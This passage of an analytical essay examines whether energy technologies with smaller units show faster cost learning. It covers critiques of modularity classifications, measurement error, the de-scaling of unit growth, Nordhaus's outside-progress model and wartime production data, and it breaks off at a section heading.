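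The boundary between the groups is also hard to justify from the numbers. Pipelines, the last type included in the modular group, averaged an overrun of 14%, and roads, the first excluded, averaged 15%. Moving roads into the modular group would widen the gap, to about 14% against 64%, because any division of a ranked list produces a difference between its top and bottom.

The gap between the two groups also depends on which project types each contains. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, so the 12% average overrun describes pipelines more than solar panels. Information technology makes up 5,360 of the 10,399 other projects and has an average overrun of 73%. Excluding it lowers that group's average from 54% to 33%, which halves the gap. Software is also an odd example of low modularity, since programmers routinely build new systems from reusable components.

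Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend the classification on engineering grounds, arguing that the four types are as close to perfectly modular as projects get in practice. They list the building blocks of each type, such as the pipes, fittings, valves and pumps in a pipeline. They kept every other type in the comparison group because comparing modular projects with only the worst performers, such as nuclear storage and the Olympic Games, would have led to accusations of cherry-picking. They also report that the pattern of overruns holds across data sources, project sizes and periods, and they consider the two-group split conservative because it reduces statistical power.

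The engineering argument is convincing for solar farms, where the same cell repeats at every level. It is weaker for pipelines, because many water projects use the same pipes, valves and pumps but are in the other group. The remaining defences concern the comparison group and the quality of the overrun data, not the decision to select the modular group from the top of the ranking. The researchers say their robustness tests were mainly at the level of the 23 types and were not specific to the division into two groups. They call for other researchers to replicate the result with new data before anyone fully accepts the theory.

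Even a successful replication would not show that modular technologies have higher learning rates. An overrun compares a project's cost with its budget, while a learning rate compares the cost of later units with that of earlier ones. A pipeline company can meet every budget without its costs ever falling, and managers can keep underestimating the cost of a technology that gets cheaper every year. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that lower risk allows more repetition and so faster learning, but they leave the correlation between modularity and learning rates for future research. Their data also provide little evidence about small size, since a solar farm or a long-distance pipeline is a large investment assembled from repeated parts.

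### How errors in size change the slope

Uncertainty about unit size can make the correlation with learning rates look either too weak or too strong, depending on how the errors arise. Random errors make it look too weak. They spread the points sideways along the size axis without changing their learning rates, so the fitted line has to cover a wider range of sizes with the same range of rates. If the errors are unrelated to the true sizes and to the learning rates, then

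fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true sizes and E is the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. The results of Sweerts and colleagues imply that their recorded sizes have a standard deviation of nearly three orders of magnitude. If errors of about one order of magnitude are typical, the fitted slope is about an eighth too shallow. With errors of two orders of magnitude, it is only about half as steep as the true one.

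An engineer who wants to know how much shrinking a unit might help needs the true slope. A forecaster estimating the learning rate of a new technology will make better predictions with the slope flattened by measurement error, provided their measure of the technology's size is as rough as the measures in the dataset.

Errors that depend on the outcome have the opposite effect. Suppose unit size had no relationship with learning, and every technology had two defensible sizes a hundredfold apart, like a wind turbine and a wind farm. A researcher who always chose the smaller size for technologies with above-average learning rates, and the larger size for the others, would find a slope of about 0.8 percentage points per tenfold change in size. That is more than half the slope that Sweerts and colleagues report.

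Nothing suggests that they chose sizes in this way, and their rule about generation chains limits the scope for it, but the problem can arise without bad faith. Solar power is famous for its falling costs and its small panels, and a researcher who thinks of it as the standard example of a granular technology will naturally count panels. Having engineers who have not seen the learning rates assign the sizes would remove this influence. Refitting the line with each technology moved up or down one level would show how much of the slope depends on the choice of unit.

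## Do learning rates mix up learning with bigger units?

A conventional learning rate counts every fall in cost per megawatt as learning, including savings that come only from building larger units. Units of some technologies have grown far more than those of others, so including these savings could create or hide a correlation between unit size and learning rate. The correlation appears to remain after a correction for unit growth, but the correction is rough and doesn't remove other kinds of savings that may favour small technologies.

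### How unit growth changes the measured rate

Suppose that cost per megawatt depends on both the number of units built so far, N, and the capacity of each new unit, k:

cost per megawatt ∝ N^(−b) × k^(−s)

Here b measures learning and s measures economies of unit scale. Suppose also that k grows in proportion to N^g, so g is the number of doublings in unit size for each doubling in the number of units. Each new unit adds k megawatts, so cumulative capacity grows as N^(1+g). An analyst who plots cost against cumulative megawatts then measures the exponent

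(b + s × g) / (1 + g)

This is a weighted average of b and s, and the weight on s rises as units grow faster. If b = 0.1, s = 0.3 (the value implied by the 0.7 rule) and g = 1, the measured exponent is 0.2, which is a learning rate of about 13%. The true rate, per doubling in the number of units of a fixed size, is about 7%.

A forecaster can use the 13% rate as long as units keep growing at the same pace. Once units reach a practical maximum size, the rate drops to 7%. Ten more doublings of capacity would then cut cost by about half, whereas the 13% rate would predict a cut of about three-quarters. Pratama and colleagues warn that forecasters can overestimate cost declines in this way for technologies near their maximum unit size, and underestimate them for young technologies whose units have yet to grow.

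Unit growth can make the conventional learning rate too high or too low. That rate reflects an average of the learning effect, b, and the size effect, s, so it is too high only if s is larger than b. Under the 0.7 rule, doubling the size of a unit cuts cost per megawatt by 19%. If a technology's true learning rate is above 19% per doubling of units, unit growth therefore lowers the measured rate, because each doubling of megawatts then takes less than a doubling of units.

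### Removing the effect of size

Healey tried to separate the two effects in 16 cost series covering 12 energy technologies, in an interim report that received only limited review. His method, called de-scaling, has four steps:

1. Take from earlier studies an estimate of how much cost per megawatt changes when unit size changes. Where estimates differ, use the midpoint.
2. For each year, calculate how many dollars per megawatt the change in average unit size would have saved or added if nothing else had changed.
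3. Remove that amount from the actual change in cost, and add up what remains year by year. The result is an estimate of what the technology would have cost if its units had stayed the same size.
4. Fit Wright's law to these adjusted costs, using the cumulative number of units instead of cumulative megawatts.

Healey also calculated the intermediate combinations. The third column of the table below shows the result of applying the formula to the example above, and the other columns give his results.

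| Cost | Measure of experience | Example | Danish wind | Median of 16 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Megawatts | 13% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Original | Units | 24% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
| De-scaled | Megawatts | 3% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| De-scaled | Units | 7% | 10.6% | 2.9% |

Counting units instead of megawatts raises the median learning rate from 6.5% to 9.3%, because most technologies went through fewer doublings of units than of capacity. Removing the effect of unit size then lowers it to 2.9%.

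Compared with the conventional rate, the de-scaled rate per unit is lower in 11 series and higher in five. For coal the two are almost the same, at 13.4% and 13.6%, even though coal units grew enormously. The rate falls from 4.5% to −1.6% for combined-cycle gas plants and from 22.6% to 16.5% for solar modules. For heat pumps it rises from 13.8% to 21.4%. Their units halved in size, which should have made each kilowatt more expensive, so the conventional rate understates the learning.

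The solar figure is probably wrong, because Healey removes the savings from scale in dollars rather than as a percentage. Modules cost about $61 per watt at the start of the series, when a modest percentage saving was worth several dollars. The method keeps adding those dollars back for the rest of the series, although a module cost only $3.85 per watt by 2001. The resulting de-scaled cost for 2001 is $13.47 per watt, which implies that modules would have cost about three and a half times as much if they had not grown fourfold. Even the larger of Healey's two midpoint estimates of scale effects for solar implies that they would have cost only about 39% more.

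Removing a percentage instead gives solar modules a learning rate of roughly 27% per doubling of units, higher than the conventional rate. The same change lowers the rate for heat pumps to about 17%, which is still above their conventional rate. The flaw matters much less for coal and wind, whose costs changed far less over the period.

### How much depends on the assumed scale effect

The results also depend heavily on the estimates of scale effects used in the first step. Healey found 14 estimates for nuclear power, ranging from a fall of about 40% in the cost per megawatt when reactor size doubles to a rise of about 11%. When he used the estimates with the strongest economies of scale for every technology, the median de-scaled rate was about 1.5%. It was 12.9% with the weakest, many of which imply that larger units cost more per megawatt, and 6.2% with the estimates he judged most reliable.

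The de-scaled learning rate for Danish wind turbines ranges from 7.3% to 39.5%, depending on which estimate of the effect of size on cost is used. The higher figure comes from a study that Healey records as finding that cost per megawatt rises with size. But the equivalent exponent in his appendix, 0.852, means that cost per megawatt falls with size, so one of the two entries must have the wrong sign.

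Another approach is to estimate b and s together by regressing cost on both cumulative output and unit size. Healey tried this at a reviewer's suggestion, with inconclusive results. In many of his series, unit size and cumulative output have a correlation above 0.9. If size rises in step with the number of units, the regression can estimate only the total, b + s × g. With g = 1, strong learning and weak scale effects (b = 0.3, s = 0.1) produce the same costs as weak learning and strong scale effects (b = 0.1, s = 0.3).

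Pratama and colleagues estimated the two effects from historical data anyway, at both the unit and project levels. The table compares their conventional learning rates with the rates they found after separating the two effects.

| Technology | Conventional rate | Separated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 27.3% | 22.1% |
| Onshore wind | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Coal | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| Nuclear before 1967 | 21.1% | −11.7% |
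| Offshore wind | −6.8% | −27.5% |

The onshore wind result is plausible and close to the worked example. The last two rows are not believable as measurements of learning. The model offsets their strongly negative rates with huge economies of scale. It implies that doubling an offshore turbine's capacity would raise its total cost by only 5%, and doubling a reactor's capacity would raise its total cost by only 15%. Large estimates that offset each other are typical of a regression that can't separate the effects of two variables. Pratama and colleagues do report that their model fits past costs better than a conventional learning curve, but models with more parameters usually fit past data better.

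### When bigger units cost more

Wind turbines are a good test of the correction because larger ones are not necessarily cheaper to make. The energy a turbine captures rises with the square of its rotor diameter, while the mass of the rotor and many other parts rises with the cube. In *Learning Curves and Changing Product Attributes*, Coulomb and Neuhoff (2006) modelled generator costs as rising with the square of the diameter, tower and gearbox costs with the cube, and assembly costs in direct proportion. They then fitted this cost model and a learning curve together to more than 1,500 German list prices from 1991 to 2003, when the average rotor grew from about 27 to 65 metres.

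They found a learning rate of about 12%, compared with 5% to 6% in earlier studies of turbine prices. Part of the difference arises because they used global capacity, while the earlier studies used German capacity. The rest is consistent with their finding that, by the end of the period, larger turbines cost more per unit of energy captured. Manufacturers had used some of their progress to make bigger machines possible, and that progress did not lower prices.

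Developers still had reasons to buy the bigger machines, which reduce the cost per kilowatt of grid connections and project development. The estimates that Healey collected fit this explanation. Two estimates for turbines alone put the effect of size on cost close to zero, while those for whole wind farms imply that doubling the size cuts cost per megawatt by about 6% to 9%. The right correction for wind therefore depends on whether the cost data cover turbines or complete farms.

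If experience allows engineers to build larger units, as with wind turbines, some of the savings from size are a result of learning, and de-scaling removes them. Pratama and colleagues model this link by letting the size that a technology can reach without a penalty grow with experience. For onshore wind, the limit rises by 2.2 megawatts with each doubling in the number of turbines, and the model cancels the extra savings from scale if manufacturers go beyond it. On this view, the de-scaled rate measures how much cheaper a unit of constant size becomes, and leaves out what producers learn about building larger ones.

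### Does the correlation with unit size survive?

Unit growth would create a false correlation only if it raised the learning rates of small technologies more than those of large ones. Healey's results show little sign of this. After de-scaling, the median rate rises from 17.8% to 18.4% for the three series whose units stay below 25 kilowatts (solar modules, home and commercial solar systems, and heat pumps), and falls from 5.5% to 2.3% for the other 13.

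A rank correlation is a fuller check. It compares the technologies' order by size with their order by learning rate, so a few extreme rates can't dominate it. A value of −1 would mean that every technology had a higher learning rate than all the larger ones. The figures below are calculated from Healey's published rates and sizes, excluding ethanol and liquefied natural gas plants, whose size is not an electrical or heating capacity.

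| Sample | Conventional rates | De-scaled rates |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 series | −0.76 | −0.73 |
| One series for each of 10 technologies | −0.75 | −0.62 |

The correlation changes little in the full set, but that set counts nuclear power three times and solar and wind twice each. With one series per technology, the correlation is weaker and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about −0.65 for a sample of ten. The correlation is −0.71 under the strongest assumed economies of scale and about −0.4 under the weakest. Unit growth therefore probably does not explain the whole pattern, but ten technologies are too few to show how much it contributes.

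This comparison uses the same technologies before and after the correction, whereas Wilson and colleagues' de-scaled correlation uses about half as many technologies as their conventional one. Healey is one of their co-authors and their de-scaled sample is about the size of his, so the two analyses probably share much of their data. Their result is therefore better treated as similar evidence presented again than as independent confirmation.

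De-scaling also treats small and large technologies unequally. It removes the savings from building a bigger power plant but keeps the savings from building a bigger solar factory. Pratama and colleagues acknowledge that their separated learning rates still include economies of scale in factories and supply chains, as well as the effects of research spending and regulation. This biases the comparison towards small units if the question is whether they produce more learning. It matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which technology will become cheaper.

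*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* points out that costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to current output. De-scaling does not remove these reductions from the learning rate either.

### Prices instead of costs

Researchers often use selling prices because manufacturers keep their costs private. Coulomb and Neuhoff say price is a good substitute only while its ratio to cost stays constant. Sellers can charge more when they have few competitors or when demand exceeds supply, as it did for turbines in the United States in 2005. List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Wind developers reportedly negotiated discounts from about 2000, so actual prices would have fallen faster than published ones.

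Changing profit margins affect the measured learning rate most when the record is short. Suppose the true learning rate is 10%, but competition reduces the price from 40% above cost to cost itself. The measured rate is nearly 20% if this happens over three doublings of output, but less than 12% if it happens over twenty.

Temporary shortages and gluts mostly add noise to a comparison of many technologies, because they can push a learning rate up or down. A long decline in profit margins would bias the comparison, because studies of panels, batteries and appliances tend to use market prices, while studies of power plants more often use construction costs. If competition has gradually reduced margins on mass-produced goods, the learning rates for those goods are too high and the correlation with unit size looks too strong. The opposite would hold if manufacturers had gained market power and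 raised their margins.

### Short records and missing early production

*A review on learning effects in prospective technology assessment* (Thomassen, Van Passel and Dewulf, 2020) graded 444 learning rates by the number of data points, the number of doublings and the fit of the curve. It treated a rate based on fewer than three doublings as a rough estimate that other researchers should preferably not use. The top grade required at least 7.7 doublings. Many of the studies did not report how many doublings or data points they used.

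Four of the 16 series in Healey's report cover fewer than three doublings of capacity: hydropower, ethanol, combined-cycle gas, and nuclear reactors in the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Hydropower capacity doubled only 1.27 times between 1971 and 1997, while its cost fell by about 10%. If the final cost had been 10% higher, a learning rate calculated from the first and last years would be below 1% instead of about 8%. The same change would lower the rate for solar modules by less than one percentage point.

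Healey fitted a conventional learning rate of 7% for hydropower, while Sweerts and colleagues used 1%. Using his figure in their dataset would make the slope of learning rate against unit size only about 6% shallower. Random errors like this mainly add scatter, but the short records are concentrated among large technologies, so errors that happen to fall in the same direction could change the slope.

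A short record may also cover an unusual period. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the construction cost of American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. A researcher with data only from 1970 to 1990 would conclude that coal had a negative learning rate. In Healey's coal series, the conventional learning rate was 25% between 1936 and 1973, when units were growing fastest, and negative before and after.

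Missing production from before the record begins has a more predictable effect, which is to lower the measured learning rate. For example, suppose a technology has a learning rate of 20% and 1,000 megawatts of cumulative capacity, but a researcher has records of only the latest 100. Builders then add 3,000 megawatts. True capacity has doubled twice and cost has fallen by 36%, but the researcher sees growth from 100 to 3,100 megawatts, or almost five doublings, and calculates a learning rate of about 9%.

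This error lowers the measured rate whenever costs are falling. It therefore strengthens the correlation with unit size if large technologies have longer unrecorded histories, and weakens it if small ones do. Researchers can avoid the error by including an estimate of the existing stock, as Healey did for hydropower by starting from 290 gigawatts. But a technology that starts with so much capacity takes decades to double it, so the data then cover few doublings.

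### Changes in the product

A learning curve makes a fair comparison only if the product stays the same. During the Second World War, American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships with less and less labour, a classic example of learning. Coulomb and Neuhoff cite a later analysis which found that part of this reduction came from extra capital equipment and from lower quality, measured by how often the ships fractured.

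Quality can also improve without appearing in the learning rate, as when taller wind turbines reach faster winds. Coulomb and Neuhoff estimate that about 70% of the extra wind energy available at greater heights raises a turbine's output per kilowatt of capacity rather than its rated capacity, so they adjusted their prices for tower height.

McNerney and colleagues attribute the rise in coal plant construction costs after 1970 at least partly to pollution controls. A plant with these controls costs more per megawatt but does less harm, so its higher cost doesn't show that builders became less skilled. Tighter safety rules had a similar effect on reactors. Such requirements added heavily to the cost of large plants, and to that extent they make the correlation between unit size and learning rate look stronger. But cost per unit of capacity also leaves out improvements in small products, such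 as batteries becoming lighter for the energy they store. Adjusting only the large technologies for quality would therefore replace one bias with another.

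## Do falling costs cause mass production, rather than the reverse?

Even with perfect data on cost, output and quality, a learning curve would not show whether production made a product cheaper or a falling price made people buy more of it. The second possibility, reverse causation, usually occurs alongside outside progress, which is the cost decline that would happen without production of the item itself. Together they can make the estimated learning rate several times too high. They could also explain why small technologies appear to have higher learning rates, but only if outside progress is much faster for those technologies.

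### A learning curve without learning

*How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives an example in which falling costs cause production to grow. Suppose the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, such as advances in basic science, and every 20% cut in price doubles demand. In 1976, manufacturers make 0.2 megawatts of panels every two years and have made 0.4 megawatts in total. By 1978, the price has fallen by 20%, sales have doubled to 0.4 megawatts, and the total is 0.8 megawatts. By 1980, the price has fallen by another 20%, sales have doubled again to 0.8 megawatts, and the total is 1.6 megawatts.

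In this hypothetical industry, cumulative production doubles each time the cost of solar panels falls by 20%. An analyst would therefore find a perfect learning curve with a learning rate of 20%, close to the rate for real solar panels, even though nobody in the industry has learned anything from making panels. If a government bought extra panels to bring the price down, the price would not change.

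### Nordhaus's model

Real industries probably have both learning and outside progress. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined the two in a simple model with one equation for cost and one for demand:

unit cost = C × Z^(−b) × exp(−a × t)

output = D × (unit cost)^(−e) × exp(d × t)

Here Z is cumulative production, t is time in years, and C and D are constants. The exponent b is the true effect of experience, and a is the annual rate of outside progress. Demand grows at the rate d for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes. The elasticity e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Nordhaus assumes that prices move in proportion to costs and that producers make exactly what buyers demand.

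If output grows at a steady rate g, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate. Let p be the annual rate at which cost falls. The two equations then become

p = a + b × g

g = d + e × p

Substituting each into the other gives

p = (a + b × d) / (1 − b × e)

g = (a × e + d) / (1 − b × e)

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production measures the ratio of p to g, which is

measured exponent = (a + b × d) / (a × e + d)

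The solution holds only if b × e is less than 1. Otherwise each price cut would bring in enough new sales to cause a larger price cut, and growth would accelerate without limit.

The table below applies the formula to a technology with b = 0.15, which is a true learning rate of 9.9%.

| Outside progress (a) | Demand growth (d) | Elasticity (e) | Growth of output (g) | Measured learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
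| 3% | 5% | 0.5 | 7.0% | 33% |
| 3% | 20% | 0.5 | 23.2% | 18% |
| 3% | 5% | 2 | 15.7% | 21% |
| 0% | 5% | 0.5 | 5.4% | 9.9% |

These results are easier to understand if we divide the first of the two steady-growth equations by g:

measured exponent = b + a / g

The distortion is the rate of outside progress divided by the growth rate of output. In the first row, output takes almost ten years to double. Outside progress alone cuts the cost by about 26% in that time, and the analyst credits all of it to the doubling. In the second row, output doubles in three years, so outside progress cuts the cost by only about 9% per doubling. Slow-growing markets therefore have the most inflated learning rates.

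In the formula, more responsive demand lowers the measured rate, from 33% to 21% in the third row, because output grows faster when buyers respond strongly to price, and the same outside progress is divided among more doublings. If demand did not respond to price at all, the measured rate in the first row would rise to 41%. Much of what researchers call reverse causation is therefore a more general problem, which arises whenever cost falls for outside reasons while production happens to be growing.

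Without outside progress, the analyst measures the true rate whatever the elasticity. Falling prices still raise production, but the extra production lowers cost by the normal amount, so each point stays on the true curve. This holds only because the model has no random shocks. If a factory finds a cheaper process by luck and wins orders as a result, it will have both low costs and high cumulative production, even when the industry has no steady outside trend.

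The values in the table are illustrative, and the distortion can be milder. In a workshop summary of the argument, Nordhaus (2011) uses outside progress of 1% a year, demand growth of 4% and an elasticity of 1. With these values, an industry with no learning appears to have a learning rate of 13%, and one with a true rate of 16% appears to have a rate of 24%.

### What the distortion means for forecasts and policy

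An inflated learning rate still gives accurate forecasts as long as output keeps growing at its past pace, because outside progress will keep contributing the same cost reduction to each doubling. The forecasts become wrong when growth changes. In the table's first row, cost falls by about 4% a year. If output growth doubled to 14% a year, the measured curve would predict that cost would fall by about 8% a year, but it would actually fall by about 5%. If growth halved, the curve would predict a fall of about 2% a year, but the actual fall would be 3.5%.

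A government that tries to push a technology down its learning curve faces a larger error. If it believes the 33% rate and pays for three extra doublings at once, it will expect cost to fall by 70%, but at the true rate of 9.9% cost will fall by 27%. Nordhaus adds that the models economists use to find the cheapest mix of energy technologies will be biased towards those whose learning rates are most overestimated.

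### Could this create the correlation with unit size?

Suppose experience lowers the cost of every technology at the same true learning rate of 9.9%. Small technologies will still have higher measured rates if their ratio of outside progress to output growth is higher. Faster outside progress alone doesn't guarantee this, because their markets often grow faster too, and faster growth reduces the distortion.

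Sweerts and colleagues' fitted line gives learning rates of 17% for a 10-kilowatt device and 11% for a 100-megawatt plant, which correspond to exponents of 0.27 and 0.17. If the true exponent is 0.15 for both, the ratio of outside progress to output growth has to be about 0.12 for the device and 0.02 for the plant. If output grows by 20% a year for the device and 5% for the plant, outside progress has to be about 2.4% a year for the device and 0.1% for the plant.

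A gap of that size is plausible, because makers of batteries and appliances can benefit from progress in electronics and materials, while much of the cost of a dam is earthworks and concrete. But if both technologies had outside progress of 1% a year, the distortion would work the other way. The device would have a measured learning rate of 13% and the plant 22%, so equal outside progress would hide a real advantage of small size.

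Outside influences can also raise costs, as tighter safety and pollution rules did for reactors and coal plants, and slow growth magnifies their effect on the measured learning rate. If rules add 2% a year to the cost of a technology whose output grows 5% a year, a true learning rate of 9.9% becomes a measured rate of −19%. If output grew 20% a year, the same rules would leave a measured rate of about 3%. This may be the easiest way for the model to produce the observed pattern, because it requires only that the tightening rules applied mainly to large, slow-growing technologies.

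Price-responsive demand is a weaker explanation. Buyers of small consumer products may well respond more strongly to price than electricity companies do when choosing a power plant, but in Nordhaus's model that would lower the small products' measured learning rates.

### Why output and time are hard to separate

In principle, a researcher could separate learning from outside progress by regressing cost on both cumulative production and time. Nordhaus tried this with data on the productivity of American businesses from 1948 to 2007. With cumulative production as the only explanatory variable, the exponent was 0.28, a learning rate of about 18%. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. At that rate, cumulative production alone would have raised productivity by about 8% a year. The actual increase was about 1% a year, so the time trend must have been strongly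 negative to offset most of the effect.

He found similar instability in 34 separate industries. When he left out the time trend, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. Across the industries, the learning rates estimated with and without the trend were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009.

The regression fails because cumulative production usually rises almost smoothly over time. An industry whose output grows by 10% a year has already produced about ten times the coming year's output. A normal year therefore adds 10% to the total, and a bad year, with output a fifth lower, still adds 8%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for this smoothing. If annual growth in production averages 10% and typically varies by 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative production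 varies by only about 2 points. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, cumulative production is close to a straight line, so a regression can't separate its effect from the effect of time.

Lafond and colleagues compared learning curves with simple time trends as ways to forecast costs, using records for 51 products. They repeatedly fitted both to a few years of data and used each to predict later costs. The learning curve was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Its success in forecasting is therefore weak evidence that experience lowers costs, since a method that ignores experience does almost as well.

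Their estimates also show how strongly the measured learning rate depends on market growth. The annual rates in the table below are logarithmic, and the learning rates come from their fitted exponents.

| Product | Annual fall in cost | Annual growth in cumulative production | Measured learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3.9% | 2.3% | 69% |
| Geothermal electricity | 4.9% | 5.2% | 47% |
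| Solar panels | 12.1% | 31.8% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 5% |

Isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines became cheaper at almost the same annual rate, but the measured learning rate, the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, is 69% for the alcohol and 5% for the turbines. A simpler explanation than a large difference in learning, which is unlikely, is that outside progress cut both costs by a few percent a year, while cumulative production took 30 years to double for the alcohol and two years for the turbines. Part of the difference may also come from the method, because the researchers had to estimate production from before each record began, and they note that their correction raises the learning exponents of slow-growing products.

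Geothermal plants have far larger units than solar panels, yet their measured learning rate is twice as high. On Sweerts and colleagues' trend line, a plant of a few tens of megawatts would have a learning rate of about 12%. This exception shows that slow growth can outweigh any effect of unit size on the measured rate, though a single exception doesn't refute a trend with so much scatter.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the fall in unit cost as cumulative output grows is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that organisations' learning from experience causes it. Wright offered three explanations for his aircraft data, and Thompson says only one of them clearly involves such learning. Thompson also simulated industries in which demand responded to price, but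 cost depended only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, standard regressions on the simulated data showed an effect of experience that did not exist.

The persistent shocks make the false result more convincing, because ordinary significance tests assume that each year's error is independent of the last. If a product that is unusually cheap this year is likely to be unusually cheap next year, twenty years of data contain much less information than twenty independent observations, and the standard errors are too small. In Nordhaus's simplest regression, the correlation between one year's error and the next was 0.89.

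Researchers have observed learning directly in some factories. What's New Under the Sun describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant in its first year after a major redesign. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, following a straight line on logarithmic scales, although the plant made no major changes to its equipment. In one case, workers noticed that two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly, and engineers fixed this by changing the chemical composition of the plastic in one of them. When a second shift started halfway through the year, its defect rate matched the first shift's on its first full day, so the plant had built the improvements into its procedures. This is good evidence that learning happens, but a fall in defects at one plant doesn't show how much of an industry's long-run cost decline comes from experience.

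### Arms production in the Second World War

To measure that share, researchers need production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found a close approximation in American arms production during the Second World War. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and events on the battlefield largely determined what the military ordered. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 officials had cut the list to three, putting speed of delivery first and dropping price.

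Wartime production also did not grow exponentially. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labour needed for each car continued to fall. Such a collapse in production provides the variation a regression needs to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

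The researchers assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, with 124 for aircraft, 23 for Ford products and 5 for ships. The second has unit costs for 523 products from all categories of war materiel, but at only two dates each. The third has ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. The main regression uses seven of these, because the researchers left out totals that overlapped with other series, and also the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing and saw its prices rise.

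| Data | Series | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Outside share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates here come from the published exponents. The outside share is the part of the average cost decline that the regression attributes to the passage of time, with the rest attributed to experience. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, describes the contributions of outside progress and experience as roughly similar.

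The three estimates differ in reliability. The labour figure is the most precise, but installing more machinery also reduces labour hours, even if total cost does not fall. The experience effect in the contract prices is not statistically significant in the main regression with a time trend. It disappears when each branch has its own trend, though the range of uncertainty still includes the original estimate. The results also depend on estimates of how much of each product companies had made before the war. The researchers tried many alternatives, and only implausible ones raised the outside share above about 70%.

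It is also uncertain what the time trend represents. Lafond and colleagues intended it to capture general progress, such as improvements in the wider economy. But *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, after accounting for labour and capital. Unit costs in the 523-product dataset meanwhile fell by about 5% a year for reasons unrelated to each product's own output. Arms makers may have been recovering from the disruption of converting their factories, or learning from one another. If they were learning from one another, some of the fall in costs attributed to the time trend came from experience with other weapons, and a programme that expanded the whole arms industry would have lowered costs by more than the learning rates in the table imply. The researchers looked for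 this spillover by adding total war production to the regression, but the results were inconsistent.

If the outside share for energy technologies were one half, the true exponent would be half the measured one, and the 23% learning rate for solar panels would fall to about 12%. If the same share applied to every technology, the gap in learning rates between a 10-kilowatt device and a 100-megawatt plant on the fitted line would narrow from about 6 percentage points to about 3. The correlation with size would remain, because halving every exponent leaves the technologies in the same order.

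The correlation would disappear only if the outside share were higher for small technologies. If the true learning rate were 6.7% at every size, outside progress would have to account for about 63% of the small device's cost decline and 41% of the large plant's to produce the fitted line. The gap between those shares is smaller than the range in the wartime data, so the explanation doesn't need extreme values. But the wartime estimates do not show that small products had higher outside shares. The labour dataset, which consists mostly of aircraft, has a higher learning rate and a lower outside share than the broader set of munitions. This is evidence against the claim that large, expensive units have low learning rates, but it is weak because one dataset measures labour and the other measures total cost.

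### Productive factories won more orders

Even if battlefield needs determined how many bombers the military bought, officials still chose which factories would build them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses records from 61 American aircraft plants to show that this choice creates reverse causation. Production lines that accumulated more experience had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. In a standard learning regression, their high productivity appears to result from experience, when they received at least some of the orders because they were already productive.

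This weakens the wartime estimate based on labour hours, because most of its series are for individual aircraft plants. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of repeat orders may limit their argument at the firm level. Their other two datasets are less affected, because moving an order between factories does not change a product's total output.

To remove the problem, Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types and predicted each production line's output from the output of the same type at all other plants. Military strategy determined the mix of types. Demand for fighters rose in 1940 and 1941 as the United States supplied its allies, demand for bombers surged in 1943, and demand for transport aircraft grew rapidly later, as ground operations expanded. A plant that made bombers therefore received more orders in 1943 whether or not it was efficient.

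A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The effect was about the same after adjusting for each plant's floor space, so extra buildings do not explain it. Production can therefore lower costs, and reverse causation does not fully explain the wartime learning curve.

For the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60% more in plants that were already using their equipment intensively at the start of the war than in other plants. These plants were more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to assembly-line methods, and they contracted out more work and did more to limit absenteeism. Their managers had more reason to find better methods because they could not meet their orders by running existing equipment for longer. If this also holds in peacetime, market growth may affect how much producers learn from each doubling,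 and producers of fast-growing technologies might learn more for reasons unrelated to unit size.

The two wartime studies disagree about whether cumulative or current production matters. Lafond and colleagues found that current production had almost no effect once they accounted for cumulative production and time. Ilzetzki found that the effect of cumulative production was short-lived once the regression included current production, but cautions that the two effects are hard to separate in these data and that the result could also mean that plants forgot much of what they had learned. The difference matters to a government that pays for a temporary boost in production. Under Wright's law, the savings last after production slows, as they did for Ford's armoured car, but if current production is the cause, they may fade when the orders stop.

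### How wartime data could test unit size

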